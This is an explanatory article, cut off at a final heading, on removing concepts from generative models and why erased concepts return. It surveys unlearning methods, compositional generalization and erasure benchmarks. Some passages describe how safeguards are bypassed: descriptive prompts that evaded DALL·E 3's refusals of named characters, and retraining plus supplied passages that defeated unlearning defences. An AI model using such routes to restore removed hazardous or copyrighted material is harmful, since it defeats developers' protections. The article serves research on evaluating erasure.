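# Can erased concepts in generative models be reassembled from harmless parts?

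## What does it mean to remove a concept from a generative model?

A generative model is a program that produces new text or images after training on a very large collection of examples. Most of those examples come from the web, and nobody can check them all. *VisualErase* (2026), a paper on image generators, attributes these models' ability to reproduce copyrighted styles, recognisable people and explicit content to this unchecked data. Language models raise further concerns about private details and knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Developers want to remove such material from a trained model without changing anything else. Researchers call this *concept erasure* in image generators and mostly *unlearning* in language models. The *target concept* is what the developer wants to remove, which may be an object, a style, a fact or a whole field of knowledge. Whether it can come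 back through what the model keeps depends first on how the model stores what it has learned.

### Where a model keeps what it has learned

Most of the image generators in this research are *diffusion models*. In training, the developer adds random noise to pictures, and the model learns to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and subtracts a little of the estimated noise at a time. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) used 50 such steps per image in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*. A separate network turns the user's prompt into numbers, and the model's *cross-attention* layers, which link words to visual features, use those numbers to guide each step toward a picture that matches the prompt. Lu and colleagues point out that a diffusion model still tends to produce a coherent picture when the prompt is a string of random letters.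 So a model that produces a landscape for the prompt "dog" may have lost its knowledge of dogs, or it may have lost only the link between the word and that knowledge.

A *language model* takes the text so far, assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or a piece of one), picks a token and repeats. Training adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained the research models in *Deep Ignorance* from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and processed 550 billion tokens, about eighty for every weight. Each training step changes many weights slightly, and later steps change the same weights again.

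A database administrator can find a record by its address, delete it and confirm that it is gone, but a generative model doesn't store information at such addresses. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model trained on two sentences, one saying that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday and the other that Susan lives in Philadelphia. The model can then produce the statement that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, which was in neither sentence. They call the sentences *observed information* and the conclusion *latent information*. Concepts such as "person", "Cubism" or "Spiderman" combine a large amount of both kinds, with no clear boundary that a program could use to separate them from the rest of the model.

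An English judge described generative models similarly in a copyright case. In the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith had to decide whether an image generator trained on copyrighted photographs is itself an infringing copy. She held that it is not, because the weights store no copies. In the passage that the law firm Wiggin (2025) reproduces, she describes them as the product of "the patterns and features which they have learnt over time". Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Her description is slightly too simple as a general account of the technology, since models also memorise part of their training data almost exactly, though a memorised passage has no specific location in the weights either.

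### Four ways to take something out

The most thorough way to remove a concept is to delete everything about it from the training data and train again. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. If D is the training data, F the part to forget and A the training procedure, the retrained model is A(D∖F). A method counts as *exact unlearning* only if the weights it produces have the same probability distribution as those of A(D∖F), taken over the randomness of training, so giving the same answers on some list of prompts is not enough. Retraining is often too expensive for large models, so its main use is to provide a *retrained control* against which researchers compare cheaper methods. Developers can get the same effect by removing the data before the first training run, which is called *data filtering*. O'Brien and colleagues did this for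 weapons-related biology. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, which removed 8.42% of the main training documents. They then trained filtered and unfiltered models of identical design on equal numbers of tokens, which gave them a control at a scale where most researchers lack one.

Another family of methods requires less computation and edits the finished model so that the target's name produces something else. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Concept Mining in Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2025) credits Erased Stable Diffusion, from 2023, as the first erasure method for text-guided diffusion models. A follow-up retrained selected layers to shift the model from the target to an *anchor* concept, so that a painter's name might produce a generic painting. Some of these methods adjust the weights by further training. Others calculate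 the new weights directly from an equation, as Kim and Qi (2025) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. For language models, one team built a dictionary that paired every named entity in the Harry Potter books with an anonymous counterpart, and trained the model on the altered text. Another approach pushes the model's internal activity toward random noise whenever hazardous material comes up. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, cite a finding that much of this method's effect comes from the injected noise rather than from any loss of the knowledge.

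Developers can also train against the target. Ordinary training lowers the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts its examples. *Gradient ascent* raises the loss on examples of the target. Done alone, it damages much else, so most methods minimise a weighted sum, which in the notation of Xu and colleagues is

J = λ_f L_f + λ_r L_r + γΩ.

Here L_f rewards forgetting (for gradient ascent it is the ordinary loss on the target with its sign reversed), L_r is the ordinary loss on material the developer wants to keep, and Ω penalises distance from the original weights. In the *task vector* method, the developer trains a copy of the model to be better at the target, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights. Both techniques are imprecise and can damage unrelated concepts. Lu and colleagues found that after gradient ascent on an image generator, a classifier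 recognised unrelated concepts in 52% of the pictures meant to show them, compared with 75% after a direct edit of the cross-attention weights.

Finally, a developer can leave the model unchanged and put a filter around it. A second program checks the user's prompt or the model's output and blocks whatever matches the target. Such filters miss some of the target material and block some harmless material. They also need information about what they block. A filter against Spiderman has to recognise him, so a company that removed the character from its model but used such a filter would still have information about him elsewhere in its system.

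### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues distinguish two activities that are both called "unlearning". *Removal* takes the influence of particular training data out of the weights, which requires retraining or a method proven to come close to it. *Suppression* makes certain outputs less likely. They class editing methods, gradient ascent as practised on generative models, and output filters as suppression, because none of them guarantees that the target's data no longer shape the model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, is nearly as strict. It places most gradient-based methods at the lowest of three levels, behavioural suppression, below weakened internal representations and true forgetting. Lu and colleagues take a more favourable view of gradient ascent in image models. In their tests it behaved as if it had destroyed the concept, whereas lighter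 edits seemed to steer the model away from it. The two views are compatible, because a method can seriously damage a concept without guaranteeing that the data's influence is gone.

Suppressing a record does not remove it, since the model may still carry it in its weights, where it can affect other answers or surface under an unusual prompt. Removing a record from the training data does not guarantee suppression either. If a developer deletes every document containing a certain phone number and retrains, the new model is less likely to print that number, but it still can, because it has learned what phone numbers look like from millions of others.

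Everyone agrees which data to delete to remove a phone number, but the choice is harder for a concept like Spiderman. A developer could remove all the copyrighted pictures of him that a search finds, but a model can still learn the costume from photographs of people wearing it for Halloween. Removing comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form as well might well work, but the model would also lose a great deal that nobody wanted to remove. The concept itself doesn't determine where to stop between these extremes. The retrained control has the same problem, because each choice of what to exclude produces a different "model trained without Spiderman". A researcher who reports that a method matches retraining therefore has to specify what the retraining left out.

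Something close to this has happened with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contains no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it does include people's own photographs, some from Disney World. Bogen and colleagues show that the prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produces an easily recognisable Mickey. The simpler reading is that the concept was already present in those photographs, not that the model rebuilt it from harmless parts.

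### Three ways for a target to return

The Mickey Mouse case shows why it matters where an erased concept that reappears came from. A restaurant that wants to stop serving lasagne can illustrate the three possible sources.

After a concept is removed, a model may stop generating it when asked for it by name but still generate it when asked indirectly. Such a model has *residual knowledge*, meaning that the concept is still stored in it and can be reached by a route that wasn't blocked. Barez and colleagues argue that removal methods based on further training mostly mask a capability and leave the mechanisms behind it in place. They cite experiments in which supposedly forgotten knowledge came back after a little more training, even on harmless, unrelated text.

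Now suppose the cook has never heard of lasagne. The cook makes meat sauce, white sauce and sheets of pasta for other dishes, and one evening layers them in a tin and bakes them. This is *recomposition*: the model has no stored copy of the target and produces it from other things it has learned. Only this is reassembly in the strict sense. The deleted phone number could return this way. Barez and colleagues worry that dangerous capabilities could too, and give the example of a model that rebuilds security exploits out of basic programming concepts. This is an argument about how capabilities arise, not an experimental result. It has some support, because generative models do produce combinations that were absent from their training data, and ordinary unlearning isn't designed to stop a model from deducing a deleted fact from the facts it keeps. Removal that does stop this is called *deep unlearning*.

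In *reintroduction*, the last of the three routes, the model has neither the concept nor the knowledge of how to build it, so someone supplies that knowledge in the prompt or a search tool fetches it. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy world of animals to show why no change to the weights can prevent this. In that world, a cat is anything with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Even a perfect deletion of "tiger" must leave "big" and "striped" in place, or the model would lose zebras too. A user can then define a tiger in one sentence, and the model will reason about tigers as well as it did before. This example falls between reintroduction and recomposition, because the user supplies the definition but the model already has the parts. It would be plain recomposition if the model had combined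 the parts without being told how.

In practice the routes overlap, but they call for different remedies. The remedy for residual knowledge is more thorough removal or, at the extreme, retraining. This stops helping once the edited model retains no more of the target than a control retrained without it. Shumailov and colleagues point out that no unlearning method can do better than a model that never saw the target. A retrained control also helps with diagnosis. If the edited model produces the target under some prompt and the control does not, the likely cause is something left behind in the weights. If both produce it, the target must have come from the parts or from the prompt, and erasing the target further won't help. The comparison depends on the accuracy of the list of deleted data, as the Spiderman and Mickey Mouse examples show. It is also noisy, because two training runs on identical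 data can give quite different outputs for the same prompt.

Because of recomposition, the developer faces an unpleasant choice between deleting the parts as well and keeping them but monitoring what the model makes from them. Deleting the parts also removes the zebra in the toy world, and might remove school chemistry from a real model.

Whether a removed concept is reintroduced depends mostly on whoever controls the model's surroundings. Xu and colleagues list places outside the weights from which deleted information can return, including document stores, caches and an agent's long-term memory. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models, which had little of the hazardous biology in their weights, still answered questions about it well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding *circuit breaking*, a form of training that scrambles the model's internal activity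 on hazardous text, made the filtered models much worse at using such passages. None of the defences they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

They also see a use for the weakness. A company that runs a filtered model on its own servers could connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for users it trusts. A developer who publishes the weights can't restrict access this way, because whoever downloads them decides what goes into the prompt and whether any filter runs.

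## Why can a model produce a combination it has never seen?

Recomposition, the return of a target through parts that the model still has, depends on *compositional generalization*, the ability to produce new combinations of things that appeared in training only separately or in other combinations. For example, an image generator trained on many chairs and many avocados can draw a chair shaped like an avocado, although its training data probably contained no such chair. Developers want this ability because a model without it could only produce variations on its training pictures, and no collection of pictures covers everything that users ask for.

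It is hard to be sure that a combination is new to a model. Bradley (2025) points out in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* that developers of large image generators don't publish their training data, so a model that draws a cat eating sushi with chopsticks may have been trained on a picture of one. A researcher who wants to be certain has to build the training set. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) did so with very simple pictures in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, and much of the later research builds on their design.

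### An experiment with eight shapes

Each picture showed one circle or triangle, either red or blue and either large or small, for a total of eight combinations. The diffusion model received three digits, one for each property, instead of a text prompt, so errors in a text-reading network couldn't cause a failure.

The 5,000 training pictures covered four of the eight combinations: the large red circle and the three shapes that differ from it in one property (the large red triangle, the large blue circle and the small red circle). The pictures therefore included both values of every property, but no shape that differed from the large red circle in more than one. Three of the four held-out combinations, such as the large blue triangle, were one change away from a combination in the training set, and the fourth, the small blue triangle, was two changes away.

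During every *epoch*, or pass through the training data, Okawa and colleagues generated 50 images and had three classifiers judge their shape, colour and size. The model got shapes and sizes roughly right by the fourth epoch, but it drew nearly everything in red, the more common colour in its training data, until about the tenth. Around the twentieth epoch it began to draw blue versions of the combinations that were one change away. The small blue triangle appeared quite suddenly around the fortieth. When the researchers added a fourth property, a white or black background, the new combinations again appeared in order of their distance from the training set. Photographs of celebrities, sorted by gender, smile and hair colour, gave roughly the same order. The researchers attribute the one exception to the larger number of women in the data, and some combinations hadn't reached full accuracy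 when training ended.

They also varied the number of pictures of a particular combination in the training set, from none to 300. About ten large blue circles were enough for the model to start learning to change colour, while the ability to change shape appeared only above a threshold. They find this somewhat reassuring for developers who filter training data, because a filter that misses a few pictures may still work if too few remain for the model to learn from. But ten pictures is a low threshold, and an experiment with coloured shapes can't show what the threshold would be for a real concept in images taken from the web.

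### Multiplying the parts

To score a combination, Okawa and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that the three classifiers gave to the right answers:

score = P(shape) × P(colour) × P(size).

A classifier that can only guess gives 0.5 for each property, and multiplied together, three such values give a score of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Three values of 0.9 give 0.729. For the small blue triangle, shape and size improved early, but the score stayed low until the model mastered colour, and then rose steeply. An additive measure of the same three probabilities showed smooth progress throughout. The researchers propose that large models may gain some of their abilities suddenly for the same reason.

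Part of this result follows from defining success as a product. The experiment itself shows that the model learns the parts at different times, and that the slowest one limits the combination.

A simple calculation in the paper shows how this plays out with more parts. Suppose a combination needs n abilities. At each training step the model has probability p of acquiring each one it still lacks, and it never loses any. After t steps, the probability that it has all of them is

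P(n) = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

With p = 0.1, a single ability reaches a 90% probability after 22 steps, three together after 32, and ten together after 44. The extra time grows only with the logarithm of n. If large models behave at all like this, one that has trained for long enough can make a very large number of combinations, most of which nobody has thought to list.

The score also gives a rough idea of what happens when a developer weakens one part. If three parts are at 0.9 and the developer lowers one to 0.3, the score falls from 0.729 to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.243. The combination now fails most of the time, but if each attempt succeeds independently with that probability, ten attempts will produce it at least once in about 94% of cases. To bring the score below 0.01, the developer would have to lower the weakened part to about 0.012. Even the drop to 0.3 cuts the score of every other combination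 that relies on this part by two thirds, including those the developer wants to keep. These numbers illustrate the formula and were not measured on an erased model. Experiments are needed to determine which parts an erasure method weakens and whether combined prompts still work afterwards.

Multiplying the parts' success rates is also valid only under certain conditions. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states two for language models: a part must succeed as often inside the combination as it does alone, and success on one part must not change the odds for another. Even when both hold, the result depends on how one counts repeated attempts. If two parts each succeed with probability 0.5, the probability that at least one of two attempts produces both is 0.4375. Giving each part its own two attempts and multiplying the results yields 0.5625, because the parts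 can then succeed in different attempts. Testing parts separately can therefore overstate how likely the model is to produce both in the same attempt.

Real image generators follow the product rule surprisingly well. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses 800 prompts that each combine three to ten parts (objects, attributes, counts and relations), often in odd ways, such as a green bagel next to a metal flamingo. People checked a large sample of the pictures part by part. The best model, Qwen-Image, got 85.3% of the parts right but got every part right in only 35.8% of prompts. If each part independently had an 85.3% chance of being right, the model would be expected to get every part right in about 38% of these prompts.

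The rule overestimates success on long prompts, though. For prompts with ten parts, it predicts that the four newest models in the study would succeed roughly one time in ten, but their measured average was close to zero. One likely reason is that parts interfere with each other, which violates the first of the two conditions. *SANEval*, a 2026 benchmark, scores how well models attach attributes to objects, grouped by the number of objects in the prompt. Google's Nano Banana scored 0.67 for colour with one object and 0.39 with more than ten, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 fell from 0.41 to 0.10 for shape.

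Language models, at least, can also learn a combined task before they learn all of its parts. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that 54 of 76 combined tasks emerged no earlier than their simpler component tasks. In the other 22, models passed the threshold for the combined task before they passed it for at least one component. A poor score on a component is therefore weak evidence that the model can't produce the combination.

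### What lets a model recombine

Okawa and colleagues compare their shapes to the mice and fruit flies used in neuroscience, which are useful for forming hypotheses but don't support firm conclusions about humans, or here about large models. Later research has explained part of the result and found conditions under which it fails.

Bradley's experiments give the clearest picture of the mechanism. Three models trained on the same computer-drawn scenes, each containing one to three objects, and then had to draw more. They differed only in how they received the objects' positions. The model that got a grid marking every object could place up to seven. One that got a list of coordinates stopped at three, and one that was given the position of a single object per scene stopped at two. In the successful model, each region of the picture depended mainly on the instruction for that region. Bradley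 proves that, in the ideal case, this is equivalent to a distribution of the form

p(picture | c₁, …, c_k) = p × p(region 1 | c₁) × … × p(region k | c_k),

where c₁ to c_k are the instructions. A model like this can fill each region just as it did in training, however many regions there are. When Bradley forced the weakest model to work in this way, its limit rose from two objects to nine. The rule can't apply directly to something like a watercolour style, which affects every pixel. In Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator, Bradley found signs of similar independence among the model's internal features.

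The type of model also matters. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) extended the shape experiment to faces, videos and several model families. Diffusion models, which predict continuous values, recombined properties well, but MaskGIT, which assembles pictures from a fixed list of pieces, did much worse. After training on faces that included unsmiling blonde women and smiling men with black hair, the diffusion model drew a convincing unsmiling blond man, while MaskGIT's version was badly distorted. The researchers changed one design choice at a time and traced most of the gap to whether a model predicts continuous values or chooses from a fixed list.

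They found that labels matter too. When they left out each label 10% of the time during training, the diffusion model failed on several unseen combinations, even though it received complete instructions during testing. Real captions also leave things out. Large and varied data sets may compensate, because they give the model more chances to learn the missing property from the pictures.

A test's result can also depend on when in training it is run. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from Okawa's group, mathematically derives the order in which a much simpler network learns properties. Those with a stronger signal and more varied examples come first. The analysis also predicts that success on an unseen combination can rise, fall and rise again early in training, because the network fits its training examples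 closely before it generalizes. The team then observed this pattern in a diffusion model. So with more training, a model may produce a combination it couldn't make before, without any new kind of data.

A model's weights can contain information about some combinations it has never seen. In *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion models trained on coloured digits and on faces. When the parts were familiar, what the models had learned held more information about a missing combination than the nearest trained category did. This resembles the latent information in the example of Carlos and Philadelphia.

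### Combinations that models fail to make

Sometimes a model can produce both parts but still can't combine them. Okawa and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 readily recoloured lizards and goldfish, but when asked for a panda in an unusual colour, it tended to change the background or the lighting instead. They suspect that its training data never showed pandas varying in colour. They also caused this kind of failure deliberately, by training a model on a dataset in which the only small shapes were triangles. When asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. Further training on missing combinations didn't fix this, and some of it overwrote what the model could already do.

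Another common error is to attach an attribute to the wrong object, so that a request for a brown dog and a black cat produces a black dog and a brown cat. Many of the attribute errors that Kamath and colleagues recorded were of this kind. Models also misplace objects. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but placed them correctly only 60% of the time. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2025), a survey of such failures, also reports problems with counting and negation. For example, a model may draw something that the prompt tells it to leave out. The survey attributes the failures partly to the attention mechanism, which handles all-or-nothing rules badly, and partly to web captions, which rarely spell out such cases.

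Newer systems still have these problems, but on harder requests. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) asked four commercial image generators for a mailbox shaped like a car. Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro) and Hunyuan 3.0 drew one, while FLUX.2 and Ideogram 3.0 drew ordinary mailboxes with wheels. Each system had only one attempt, so the result is only weak evidence of how often any of them would succeed.

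*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) collects 801 much harder prompts, such as a compass on a boat whose needle points at the setting sun. The best image model, Nano Banana Pro, fully satisfied 23.9% of them, whereas recent models score about 90% on the original GenEval, a test of simple combinations. On prompts that contradict common sense, such as a football team celebrating its defeat, Nano Banana Pro scored 27.8%. Some of these limits depend on the system around the image generator. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, GPT-Image-2.5's score rose from 14.9% to 33.0%, with the largest gains on prompts that required a calculation or exact text.

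This complicates tests of erasure. If an edited model fails to produce a combination, the original may fail too, so a tester needs to try both. An image generator that can't make a combination from a plain request may still make it once a language model has worked out the details.

### Characters that nobody named

A picture that looks like a new combination can also come from something the model has stored. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined how easily image generators draw famous characters when users don't name them. They tested five image generators (Playground v2.5, Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α, DeepFloyd IF and DALL·E 3) and one video generator, VideoFusion, on 50 characters from films, cartoons and video games. The vision model GPT-4V judged whether each character was recognisable, with an accuracy of 82.5%.

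Most of the analysis concerns Playground v2.5. It generated about 60% of the characters when prompts named them, and about 48% when prompts left out the name and described them in about 60 words. For some characters, two generic words were enough. DALL·E 3 refused requests that named a character such as Mario or Batman, but some descriptions got past its safeguards.

Some defences changed only the prompts. Using a language model to rewrite named requests as more generic ones reduced the number of recognisable characters on Playground v2.5 from about 30 to 14 out of 50. Adding *negative prompts*, which tell the generator what to steer away from, reduced it further to about four. The pictures still matched the general traits of the request, such as a cartoon mouse. The negative prompts worked best when they included the character's name, so this defence has the same drawback as the Spiderman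 filter.

Nobody had erased anything from these models, and famous characters are common in the kind of web data they train on. Two generic words can't specify a particular face, costume and set of proportions. Those details must come from the weights, where the model has linked the character to ordinary words as well as to its name. If a developer blocks only the name, anything a description can still produce is residual knowledge. The model is reproducing a character it learned rather than inventing one from harmless parts, so deleting plumbers or red hats would do needless damage.

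When a long description produces a known character, it is harder to tell whether the model recombined parts or reproduced the character from training. An illustrator who had never heard of the character might draw something close to it from a 60-word description, and a model might do the same by recomposition. A control model retrained without the character would separate the two explanations, but He and colleagues tested only existing models.

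## After erasure, do image models still produce the concept through related ones?

Developers usually check an erasure method with a *named-prompt test*, in which they ask the edited model for the target by its usual name and count how often it appears. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) also tested related concepts in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. Their benchmark, SEE (Side Effect Evaluation), includes prompts for subtypes of the target, for versions of it in different colours, sizes and materials, and for everything else the model should still be able to draw.

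### How SEE sorts its prompts

The SEE benchmark covers 79 everyday objects in 11 categories, such as vehicles, food and furniture. Each prompt names one object, alone or with up to three attributes: a size (small, medium or large), a colour (red, green or blue) and a material (wooden, rubber or metallic). Each attribute can take one of three values or be left out, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 79 × 64 = 5,056 in total.

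The prompts form a tree with categories at the top, objects below them and described versions of each object at the bottom. Erasing a concept should also erase everything below it in the tree, and Saha and colleagues call this whole group the *erase set*. For "cup", it contains the plain cup and its 63 described versions, from "small cup" to "large blue metallic cup". Everything else, from wine glasses to bicycles, is in the *preserve set*.

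They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator from 2022. UCE and RECE calculate new cross-attention weights from an equation. MACE and SPM add small trained modules to the model. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) fine-tunes the model to steer it away from the target concept, and AdvUnlearn does the same but also trains it against prompts that would bring the concept back. Each edited model produced four pictures per prompt, 20,224 in all, from the same random starting noise as the original model.

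Four programs then checked the pictures. One was CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a text label, and the other three answered questions such as "Is there a car in the image?". Their results were usually within a few percentage points of each other. The table gives the CLIP percentages.

| Method | Target appears (erase set) | Other concepts appear (preserve set) | Erased category appears through its subtypes | Attribute appears on the wrong object |
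|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 93 | 92 | 92 | 35 |
| UCE | 30 | 67 | 84 | 52 |
| RECE | 23 | 58 | 83 | 57 |
| MACE | 29 | 55 | 81 | 59 |
| SPM | 34 | 53 | 83 | 61 |
| ESD | 33 | 54 | 84 | 61 |
| AdvUnlearn | 25 | 55 | 83 | 60 |

### What came back and what was lost

After erasure, the target still appeared in 23 to 34% of the pictures for the erase set, though its plain name rarely produced it. When the researchers erased "bird", every method stopped the model from drawing a bird for the prompt "bird", but the models still drew red birds. Generally, the more a prompt differed from the erased name, the more often the target survived. This is probably because the network that processes the prompt represents a word differently depending on the words around it, so an edit fitted to "bird" works less well on "red bird".

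The averages hide large differences between objects. After erasure with SPM, cars, couches and teddy bears still appeared in more than 80% of pictures, but forks, beds and toasters appeared in only 21 to 27%. Saha and colleagues describe these last three as easy to erase. However, CLIP recognised them in only about 38% of the original model's pictures, compared with at least 95% for cars, couches and teddy bears. Much of the apparent success in erasing them therefore reflects CLIP's failure to recognise them even before the model was edited.

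Erasure most damaged the concepts close to the target. Four of the methods erased "cup" well by the usual test, leaving cups in 8 to 10% of pictures. But the share of successful wine glasses fell from 91% to between 41 and 47%. Erasing "blue couch" also left the models unable to draw a blue chair.

In the category test, the researchers erased a category, such as "vehicle", then asked for its members, such as a car or a red car. On average across the 11 categories, the erased category was still recognisable in 81 to 84% of pictures. In seven categories, the figure was above 80% for every method. For vehicles, it was 92 to 95%, compared with 96% before erasure, so removing "vehicle" had hardly any effect on cars, buses and bicycles. The methods worked better on kitchenware, where the figure fell from 95% to between 59 and 66%.

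Companies that want to remove a whole family of characters face a similar problem. *DyME* (2025) introduces a benchmark for such cases, with targets ranging from an entire brand to a single character.

### Attributes that move to another object

Saha and colleagues also examined *attribute leakage*, in which a property meant for one object appears on another. Their prompts paired an erased object that had an attribute with a second object that had none. For example, when asked for a wooden bench and a bird after "bench" had been erased, the model drew a wooden bird. The original model made this mistake in 35% of pictures, in line with the attribute errors that researchers find in unedited generators. After erasure, the rate rose to between 52 and 61%.

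Leakage was highest for size, at 67 to 76% across the four methods with results broken down by attribute, but the original model's rate was already 55%. Colour leakage rose more consistently, from 20% to between 46 and 50%. Automatic checks of size are also questionable, because a picture of a single doughnut gives little indication of whether it is large.

The researchers mapped which parts of a picture the model linked to each word. The original model linked "wooden" to the bench. The edit removed the object but left the attribute active, and the edited model linked "wooden" to the bird instead.

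### A stored car or an assembled one?

These results show that a named-prompt test misses a great deal, but they don't establish that the models reassembled the erased concepts. When an edited model draws a red car, it may retain some of the erased concept, or it may be recomposing the car from wheels, windows and bodywork learned from buses and trucks. Both would produce the same picture and the same score in SEE.

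The simpler explanation for most of the results is that the model kept some knowledge of the erased concept. The prompt "red car" still contains the word "car", and "red" gives the model no information about a car's shape. The multiplicative pattern in Okawa and colleagues' experiments also supports this explanation. A red car requires both the colour and the car, so if an edit had destroyed what the model knows about cars, "red car" should fail at least as often as "car". Saha and colleagues found the opposite, which suggests that the edits mainly weakened the response to the word on its own.

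The category test involves even less reassembly, because the model learned about cars from pictures with "car" in the caption, and an edit aimed at the word "vehicle" mostly left that knowledge intact. This is clearly a failure if the developer wants to remove every vehicle, but the method may have done what it was designed to do, which was to change the model's response to one word.

A control model retrained without any cars, but with buses and trucks, could help separate the two explanations, but SEE doesn't include one. Attribute leakage provides some relevant evidence because it shows that part of the requested combination can remain active after the object disappears. Recomposition needs surviving parts, but a model that produces a wooden bird after "bench" is erased hasn't reassembled the bench.

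Prompts that leave out the target's name test the question more directly. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 erasure methods on five targets (dog, bear, horse, cat and castle), again in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some prompts contained only words that often appear with the target in web captions. For example, a request for a jockey at a racetrack tends to produce a horse.

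With such prompts, the original model drew the target in 59% of pictures. SEOT, a method that changes the numerical form of the prompt but not the model's weights, reduced this to about 25%. STEREO, which trains the model to resist attempts to bring the target back, reduced it to 3.5%. As with the famous characters that appeared without being named, the model probably drew the remaining horses from a stored concept, since "jockey" and "racetrack" don't describe a horse's body.

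### What it costs to erase more

If a model still produces an erased concept through its variants, a developer can try to erase those too. Saha and colleagues tried this by removing all 63 described versions of a couch and all 63 of a teddy bear. When they removed the versions all at once, the models still produced the objects. Removing them one after another worked much better, and none of the models then produced a teddy bear. This comparison measured only how well the target was erased, and each of the 63 successive edits could damage something else.

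Amara, Humayun and colleagues at Google and McGill University measured that kind of damage with *EraseBench*, a benchmark presented in *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025). It covers more than 100 concepts with four kinds of relationship: objects that look alike, artists with similar styles, members of the same broader group, and pairs often mentioned together, such as the sun and the moon. For each erased concept, they tested the concept itself, its other names or subtypes, and similar concepts that should survive. If the target is "cat", "kitten" and "tabby" should disappear, while tigers and lynxes should remain. They used more than ten prompts per concept and ten pictures per prompt.

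Among objects that look alike, the original model's success rate was about 87% for targets, 90% for related names and 85% for similar concepts. UCE kept similar concepts at 83%, but the target still appeared in 42% of pictures and the related names worked in 68%. Receler, which adds small trained erasers to the model, reduced the target to 8% and the related names to 20%, but it also lowered similar concepts to 65%. Receler did much more damage among members of the same broader group, such as goldfish and guppies, where success on concepts that should have survived fell from 92% to 37%.

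Wider erasure doesn't always do more damage to similar concepts, though. AdvUnlearn left 39% of the related names working among similar-looking objects, about twice as many as Receler, but still did slightly more damage to similar concepts. In one case, it reduced cats to 19% but left kittens at 87%.

Erasing one artist's style did especially heavy damage to similar artists' styles. The original model imitated these similar artists recognisably in 69% of pictures, compared with 27% after erasure with AdvUnlearn and 23% with Receler. A style affects the whole picture and has no clear boundary, which may make it harder to remove one painter's style without affecting others.

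Some of the damage is to image quality. Erasing "cat" lowered an automatic score for freedom from visual defects from 88 to between 72 and 75 for similar animals. Eleven people who compared pairs of images generally preferred the original model's versions of unerased concepts. Amara and colleagues also tried to protect tigers, panthers and other related animals by adding them to the list of concepts the method should keep. This partly restored them, but cats gradually reappeared as the list grew.

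Unrelated concepts survived much better in EraseBench than in SEE. In the examples that Amara and colleagues list, all five methods left hot-air balloons and houses untouched. Wang and colleagues found that UCE, ESD, RECE and AdvUnlearn kept at least 93% of the original model's success on unrelated concepts. SEE's figures of 53 to 67% are surprisingly low, since they also cover mostly unrelated objects. This is possibly because 54 of SEE's 64 prompts for each object contain two or three attributes, and an edit may disturb a model's ability to combine attributes with objects even if the model can still draw each object alone.

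In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested this ability directly by comparing 17 versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which different methods had removed nudity. They measured removal with 200 prompts that tend to produce nudity, and damage with harmless prompts from T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval, two benchmarks that test whether a model can combine objects, colours, numbers and positions. They also rewrote the 200 prompts without the nudity, changing "a naked man" to "a man", for example, and checked whether the models still followed them.

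Some methods removed nudity mainly by badly damaging the model. EraseDiff removed it from all the pictures, but its average score on T2I-CompBench++ fell by 84%, and its score on the rewritten prompts fell by 93%. Scissorhands and SalUn also removed all nudity, but their average T2I-CompBench++ scores fell by 63% and 48%. SPM hardly damaged the model but removed only 59% of the nudity. On average, scores fell most for object placement (41%), followed by colour (29%). The original model scored only 0.117 out of 1 on object placement, so small changes look large as percentages.

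Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between removing a concept and preserving the model's ability to combine things, but their results include important exceptions. ACE removed 99.5% of the nudity with no loss in its average T2I-CompBench++ score, and UCE removed 93.5% with a slight gain. However, ACE scored 15% lower on the rewritten prompts, and UCE did 24% worse on GenEval's two-object prompts. Still, a method can remove nearly all the nudity that ordinary prompts produce without the model losing most of its abilities.

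### Is the damage unavoidable?

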